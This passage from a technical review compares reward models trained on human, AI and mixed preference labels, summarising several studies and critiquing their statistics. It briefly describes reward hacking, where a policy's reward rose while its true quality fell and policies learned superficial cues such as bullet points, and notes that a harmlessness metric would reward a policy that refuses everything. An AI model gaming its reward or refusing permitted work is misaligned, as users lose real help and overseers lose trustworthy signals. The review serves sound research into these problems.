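| None with the policy's own pairs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first two passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the correlation between variance and the improvement in true quality was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was negative, at −0.28 on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

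Those correlations come from only six reward models: the five trained ones and the compressed one. The compressed model is perfectly accurate and has low variance by design, which is largely why accuracy on the policy's own answers looks so bad. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy often matters in other settings. Their results also favour accuracy when training runs longer, since policies trained with the imperfect reward models plateaued earlier and sometimes got worse. In another of their experiments, the public reward model with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and training with it raised its own scores the most but didn't give the best true quality.

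Best-of-n is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. A reward model trained on mixed labels might therefore match one trained only on human labels in best-of-n but fall behind it in PPO, or the reverse.

The accuracy columns matter most to a developer with mixed labels. Training on the policy's own pairs lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback from 76% to 63%. A developer who tested only on outside pairs like these would have rejected the reward model with the highest variance and the best accuracy on the answers that matter in training. AI labels make it affordable to label pairs from the current policy, which could give the mixed-label model an advantage that would appear as a loss on a held-out test of older human-labelled pairs. The held-out test should therefore include the policy's own answers. Wen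 and colleagues found no consistent benefit from drawing test responses from the policy's own language model, but their reward models all learned from the same pairs.

The developer can measure the variance without human labels. They can score about 10 of the starting policy's answers to each prompt with both reward models, put the scores on a common scale, and compare the spreads. Random errors in AI labels shrink every margin, but the common scale corrects for this. If the mixed-label model's spread is still much smaller, that model is distinguishing between kinds of answers that the policy doesn't write.

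### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better response, so we can check whether a correct verdict rests on a sensible reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. Each was used to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward rose steadily.

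The judges differed in their reasons. In HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a reason that didn't match the reference reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In a typical mismatch, a judge would prefer the right answer because it uses bullet points, when it is better because it is kinder to an upset user. A policy trained on such verdicts learns to use bullet points.

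Lai and colleagues then scored each judge on label accuracy, which counts correct verdicts, and on a stricter measure, which counts only verdicts that are correct for the right reason. On HelpSteer3, the stricter score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the policies, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

These figures come from only seven judges, and six of them are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and four versions of those two that Lai and colleagues trained. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.68 to 0.99 for the stricter score and from −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy. Much of the contrast comes from the seventh judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the averages Lai and colleagues list for the other six policies give correlations of 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for label accuracy. Checking reasons clearly exposed one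 bad judge that accuracy had missed, but it is still uncertain whether it ranks ordinary judges much better than accuracy does.

The language model Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3 it worked from human reviewers' comments, but on the other benchmarks it had only the correct label. Judges may score higher just because they reason like Gemini, although Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators.

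Most reward models output only a number, so a developer can't apply this check to the mixed-label model itself, but the AI labeller can give reasons. Before training, the developer could have it explain a few hundred of its verdicts on the human-labelled pairs and ask people to mark the ones that are right for a bad reason. These verdicts count as correct in an agreement rate, but they can reflect a bias that will later mislead the policy. The written reasons may not be what produced the verdict, so the developer should test any suspected bias by editing the responses, for example by removing the bullet points to see whether the labeller changes its choice.

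## What direct comparisons of human, AI and mixed labels have found

For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained a reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained only on human labels. However, the crowdworkers were instructed to favour answers that engaged with a sensitive question over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

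The human and AI labels in that experiment covered different qualities, so the results can't show whether an AI label is as good as a human one on the same pair.

### AI labels in place of human ones

Lee and colleagues at Google tested replacing human labels with AI labels on three tasks. They took pairs that people had already labelled: about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and two parts of HH-RLHF, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with more than 40,000 pairs each. PaLM 2 L then labelled the same pairs. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, both from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. They used each reward model to train a policy with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. Three human raters per prompt ranked the policies' summaries and their replies on the helpfulness task. For harmlessness,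 the raters judged each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy from human labels | Policy from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% win rate | 71% win rate |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% win rate | 63% win rate |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% harmless | 88% harmless |

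The win rates are against the starting policy, which gave harmless replies 64% of the time. When the two trained policies were compared directly, people preferred the AI-label policy to the human-label policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies. The human-label reward model was more accurate on every task, by 2.4 to 8.2 points, but people didn't clearly prefer the policy trained with it on any of them.

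Part of the accuracy gap probably arises because the human-label models learned from the same pool of people who labelled the test pairs. In OpenAI's data, this overlap raised accuracy by 2.8 points, more than the whole gap on harmlessness. It may also matter on helpfulness, where the human-label model scored 76.0%. If people mislabel 25% of HH-RLHF pairs, the low end of the estimates based on agreement, a perfect reward model would score only 75% against their labels. Either the helpfulness labels have fewer errors than that, or the model learned habits that its annotators share.

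The only statistically significant difference between the two kinds of policy was in harmlessness, where the policy trained with the more accurate reward model did worse. The labeller's instructions may explain some of this difference, since they showed PaLM 2 L two worked examples in which the reply that gave more help with a crime was the more harmful one. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

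An AI judge had some influence on both policies. To choose each final checkpoint, Lee and colleagues took four that scored highly with the reward model, had a language model compare their answers with the starting policy's, and read about a dozen examples. The judge would tend to favor the human-label checkpoint closest to its own preferences, which would make the two policies more alike than the difference in labels alone would.

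Raters tend to prefer longer summaries, and the summaries averaged 164 characters for the AI-label policy, 161 for the human-label policy and 132 for the starting policy. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve relating a policy's chance of winning to the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The win rates over the starting policy fell from 71% to 59% for AI labels and from 73% to 61% for human labels, so length accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over 50%. On helpful replies, both policies had a length-adjusted win rate of 61% over the starting policy.

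In the direct comparison on summaries, correcting for length lowered the AI-label policy's win rate from 50% to 47%, although its summaries were only three characters longer on average. This correction is probably slightly too large because it relies on length ratios. A summary twice as long as its rival has a ratio of 2 and one half as long has a ratio of 0.5, and these average 1.25 rather than 1. Fitting a curve to such ratios tends to underestimate the AI-label policy's win rate at equal length.

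### Two labelling prompts that changed places

Lee and colleagues also compared two labelling prompts. One asked only which summary was better, while the other defined coherence, accuracy and coverage and had PaLM 2 L write out its reasoning first. Labels from the detailed prompt agreed with people more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate on held-out human labels (74.2% against 77.9%). People still preferred the detailed prompt's policy in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after the length correction, so choosing the reward model with the higher held-out accuracy would have led to the less preferred policy.

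The reversal in accuracy has two possible explanations. The agreement figures for the labels cover only pairs on which the human annotators felt confident. The written reasoning may also matter, because a labeller that has just argued for one answer gives it a probability close to 1. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* found such labels so overconfident that it limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which made the resulting policies less extreme.

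Lee and colleagues caution that this experiment involves only two policies. Their other summarisation results add two more label sources.

| Source of the labels | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over starting policy | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| PaLM 2 L, simple prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
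| People | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |

Two figures in a cell come from separate experiments with the same kind of labels. The corrected win rate differed between experiments by six points for the human-label policy and four for the detailed-prompt policy. These differences are as large as those between label sources. The accuracies of the four reward models span 13 points, but the corrected win rates vary too much between experiments to rank their policies.

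### Whether the sample could have shown a match

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in win rates, and conclude from this that human and AI labels produce comparable policies. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of ratings, but they report only a total for all the experiments, about 2,000 prompts with three raters each.

For one comparison, between win rates of 71% and 68%, the reported p-value of 0.07 implies roughly 1,500 ratings per policy, although rounding in the win rates makes anything from about 900 to 3,500 possible. At three raters per post, 1,500 ratings would cover 500 posts.

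Assuming the direct comparison of the AI-label and human-label policies was the same size, the 95% interval around the 50% win rate would run from 47.5% to 52.5% if the three raters' verdicts on each post were fully independent, and from 45.6% to 54.4% if the three always agreed. Raters' agreement was moderate, so the real interval lies between these. A one-sided non-inferiority test would have ruled out true win rates below a threshold somewhere between about 46% and 48%. The sample could therefore support the claim that people choose the AI-label policy at least 45% of the time, but probably not at least 48% of the time.

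A five-point margin on the win rate is wide, since on Chatbot Arena the best of nine policies trained with different reward models would beat the worst only 56% of the time. The experiment can rule out a gap that large, but a moderately worse reward model could have passed.

### Labels from a model's own judgement

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested models newer than PaLM 2 at Anthropic, without using outside labels. Its method has a pretrained language model label a set of pairs, then searches for the labels that are most consistent with each other. A set of labels scores higher if the model can predict each one from the others, and lower if it contains contradictions, such as A beating B while B beats A.

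One study compared label sources on a small public dataset by training Llama 3 70B on 2,048 pairs to judge which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. It tested the model on 933 pairs, using the majority vote of four people as the correct answer. Training on human labels, one per pair, gave an accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 65.2% for labels from GPT-4o and 68.0% for labels from an unsupervised method. The unsupervised method's lead over human labels is about 23 test pairs, so it could easily shrink on another test set. GPT-4o and single human annotators nearly tied in this direct comparison of AI-only and all-human training, though at a small scale.

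The comparison with Anthropic's production labels is more demanding. The researchers trained reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet on either 512 or about 5,000 pairs, once with production-quality human labels and once with unsupervised labels. This gave them the running example's full-human, small-human and AI-only models, but no mixed-label model. They evaluated the models on RewardBench.

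The unsupervised reward models trained on 5,000 pairs beat the ones trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% with Haiku and by 6% with Sonnet. When both methods had 5,000 pairs, the unsupervised labels were slightly better with Haiku, but the human labels were better on average with Sonnet. The human labels helped most on two difficult parts of the benchmark, hard chat and a version of the maths pairs that removes a bias. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on those parts, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

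For a developer with a strong base model, a few thousand good human labels provided information that the model's own judgement could not. In an extreme case, one of the paper's side experiments used an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The unsupervised method did no better than guessing when it labelled pairs of poems by quality, because mentioning the sun had nothing to do with how the model judged poems. Any preference specific to a company or its users poses the same problem in milder form.

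Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained one assistant against the unsupervised Sonnet reward model and another against the human-label one, each for 250,000 episodes on a mixture of maths, coding and instruction-following prompts. The two assistants scored the same on average, even though the human-label reward model had scored higher on the benchmark. Lee and colleagues' experiment had the same pattern. The assistant trained against the unsupervised reward model did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, and it learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat.

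That tie is weaker evidence than Google's because a production reward model built on Claude 4 Opus, rather than people, scored the two assistants' answers to RewardBench prompts. Any preference that Opus shares with Sonnet's unsupervised labels would favour the unsupervised assistant.

For each of their three public tasks, the researchers also built a second set of labels that was as accurate as the unsupervised set but had its errors placed at random. Llama models did substantially better with the unsupervised labels as examples in their prompt than with the second set, which qualifies the usual view that random label errors are less harmful. The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from labels that match its own understanding of the task. An AI labeller's mistakes may therefore reduce accuracy on a test only slightly and still push a policy consistently in the wrong direction.

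### Adding AI labels to human ones

None of those experiments mixed human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues did so once, on summaries. They generated new pairs with the human-label policy and the starting policy, had PaLM 2 L label them, and trained a reward model on the human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the starting policy 71% of the time, against 74% for the human-label policy, and won 48% of direct comparisons with the human-label policy. After the length correction, these figures were 61%, 67% and 46%. The uncorrected differences all favoured human labels alone, but none was significant.

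This test is harder for AI labels than the running example because the reward model already had the full set of 92,000 human labels, and the AI labels could only add to them. Lee and colleagues suggested collecting far more AI labels than human ones as a better test, but left that for later work.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used a setup closer to the running example. They had 155,577 votes by users of Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, and had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. They then trained reward models on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, on 110,000 other pairs with Gemini's labels, and on both sets together. These correspond to a small-human, an AI-only and a mixed-label model, although people labelled 29% of the mix, compared with 4% in the running example.

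When every pair counted equally, the 45,000 human labels alone gave the best result. Adding the 110,000 AI labels didn't help, although the mix did better than the AI labels alone. Comparing the mix only with the AI-only model would have made mixing look like a success.

Driss and colleagues then gave each training pair its own weight. They trained a reward model, calculated how a small change in each weight would have changed its performance on a trusted set of human preferences, adjusted the weights accordingly and repeated the process. With learned weights, the AI-only model performed much closer to the human-only one, and the model trained on mixed labels became the best of the three. So the AI labels contained useful information, but harmful labels obscured its benefit when the labels were simply pooled.

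The trusted set is an extra cost. It had 3,000 pairs in one setting and 6,796 in another, both more than the 2,000 human labels in the running example. A developer may not need so many. In a separate experiment on maths, science and coding preferences, the researchers tested budgets of roughly 1,700 to 6,800 specialist labels to add to 33,000 ordinary votes. At every budget, keeping 250 labels for tuning the weights and training on the rest worked best.

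Driss and colleagues report the average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out human labels, not accuracy, and overconfidence raises this loss. If people prefer one response 70% of the time, a reward model that puts it ahead by 0.85 points has a loss of 0.61 on that pair. One that puts it ahead by 3 points has a loss of 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 for giving both responses equal scores, even though it ranks the pair correctly. An AI labeller that judges close pairs consistently would teach such large margins. The poor result for Gemini's labels may therefore partly reflect the size of the margins, and learned weights may have helped partly by shrinking them. Neither effect would change best-of-n results, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that calibration hardly predicted the quality of a policy. They trained no policies that could settle this.

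The reward models in this comparison were also small, with half a billion parameters. The comparison of label sources did not include a model trained on all 155,577 human votes, although those votes cover exactly the same pairs as the mix. It shows that AI labels can improve on 45,000 human labels, but not how far the mix falls short of the full set.

In a simulation, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and restored the true ones on 20% of the pairs. They trained three policies with DPO or a version of it: one on all the labels pooled, one with their correction for the AI labeller's errors, and one on the original labels, which serves as the full-human reference. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's reference answers when it samples at a low temperature (with little randomness).

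| Test | Starting policy | Pooled labels | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels flipped | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model as AI labeller | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction closed about nine tenths of the gap between pooling and true labels. At a higher temperature, the corrected policy slightly outperformed the one trained on true labels, which must be chance. In the last row, the AI labeller was a small Qwen model that agreed on only 62% of pairs with the 30-billion-parameter one standing in for people, and the correction closed about 60% of the gap. The correction's success therefore seems to depend partly on the errors being random.

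These experiments lack a control trained only on the small set of human labels, which would probably have done well. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves each one with about 4% of the information in a clean label on a close pair. For every 20 true labels, the 80 noisy ones therefore add about as much information as three more true labels. The corrected policy may have matched the reference mainly because a fifth of the human labels were nearly enough on their own.

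The correction could even have given worse results than using the human labels alone. It works like untuned prediction-powered inference, which loses precision when the AI labeller agrees with people too rarely. Results for Xia and colleagues' second method, which estimates preference probabilities directly, give this some support. In an experiment on summaries, a small Qwen model supplied the "human" labels and also judged the results. Giving those labels extra weight raised the method's win rate from 71.7% to 77.6%, but the policy trained only on them reached 85.3%.

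AI judges decided most of Xia and colleagues' results. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers in the first two rows of the table, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that had supplied the "human" labels judged the third. The results show that pooling bad labels with good ones can lower scores by 10 or more points and that a correction can recover much of the loss. They don't show that a reward model trained on mixed labels satisfies people as well as one trained only on human labels. Real AI labellers are usually better than the simulated one. PaLM 2 L, for example, agreed with people on 69% to 78% of pairs.

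### People who verify and AI models that scale

In Skywork-Reward-V2, the largest mixed-label project, Liu and colleagues used human effort mainly to guide AI labellers. The training data came from 40 million public preference pairs, of which 26 million passed the checks.

The first stage had eight rounds. In each round, people verified some pairs, which formed the "gold" set. Several language models used the gold set as a guide to label other pairs, which formed the "silver" set, and a reward model was trained on the silver set. No people took part in the second stage. The reward model from the first stage and another trained only on the gold set checked the existing labels of the remaining pairs, and language models relabelled some of the doubtful ones.

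Liu and colleagues say people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests the total was closer to 100,000. People therefore judged at most 2% of the final data.

First-round ablations tested the human part by removing pieces of it. Having language models check randomly chosen pairs raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Giving those models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. Human checking raised the score the most, but the size of the gain depended on what the annotators were shown.

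| What the annotators worked with | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Ordinary human labels, where a person reads two responses and picks one, added 0.4 points. That is less than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the three groups of pairs before the experiment began. Most of the gain came from people who could look up facts and have a language model run code. "Human label" in this project therefore means a judgement that a person made with AI help and took responsibility for, and the gain is not evidence that unaided crowd workers would add as much.

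A longer experiment ran all eight rounds with and without human guidance. The average benchmark score reached about 74 without guidance and 79 with guidance, or 83 with guidance when the researchers also reversed the labels their checks had rejected and trained on those pairs. The AI-only control therefore scored 5 to 9 points lower.

Language models alone matched the gold labels on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without AI tools did worse than the guided models, matching 81% and 76%. But the gold labels came from people who used AI tools, so this test favours labellers that work in a similar way.

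Programs or language models produced most of the benchmarks' answer keys, so Liu and colleagues also tested their reward models on an internal set of human judgements. The best of the three, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is good evidence that the training data reflect real human preferences, although if the same annotators labelled the training and test pairs, some of the lead would come from the model having learned their particular preferences.

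The study did not train a reward model on human labels for all 26 million pairs, which would have cost between $2.6 million and $18 million at its estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label. It did train one on only the smaller, human-labeled gold set, and used it to filter labels. This gold model was a better filter than the first-stage model, which was trained on silver labels. People agreed with 84% of the labels the gold model kept and 88% of those it reversed, compared with 78% and 79% for the silver-trained model. Using both filters together raised agreement to 86% and 92%. The study did not compare the gold model with the final mixed-label model.

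Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. A set of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes produced the best score of any dataset on PPE's human votes, 69.4%, but a poor average over seven benchmarks, 61.7. UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model, scored 64.4% on the human votes and averaged 68.8 on the benchmarks. A developer choosing between the two by average benchmark score would have picked the AI labels, even though the model trained on human labels predicted human votes better. This comparison of label sources is cruder because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the labels may not explain the results.

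In policy training, the new reward models did better than the same team's older ones. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the best new reward model produced a policy that averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat quality. Policies trained with the older reward models scored at most 34.4, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.2. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the corresponding scores were 52.3, 49.0 and 51.2. The two new reward models tested this way ranked in the same order on benchmarks, on the internal human test and in policy training. But they differ in size and base model, not in who labelled their data, and none of the policies was compared with one whose reward model was trained on human labels alone.
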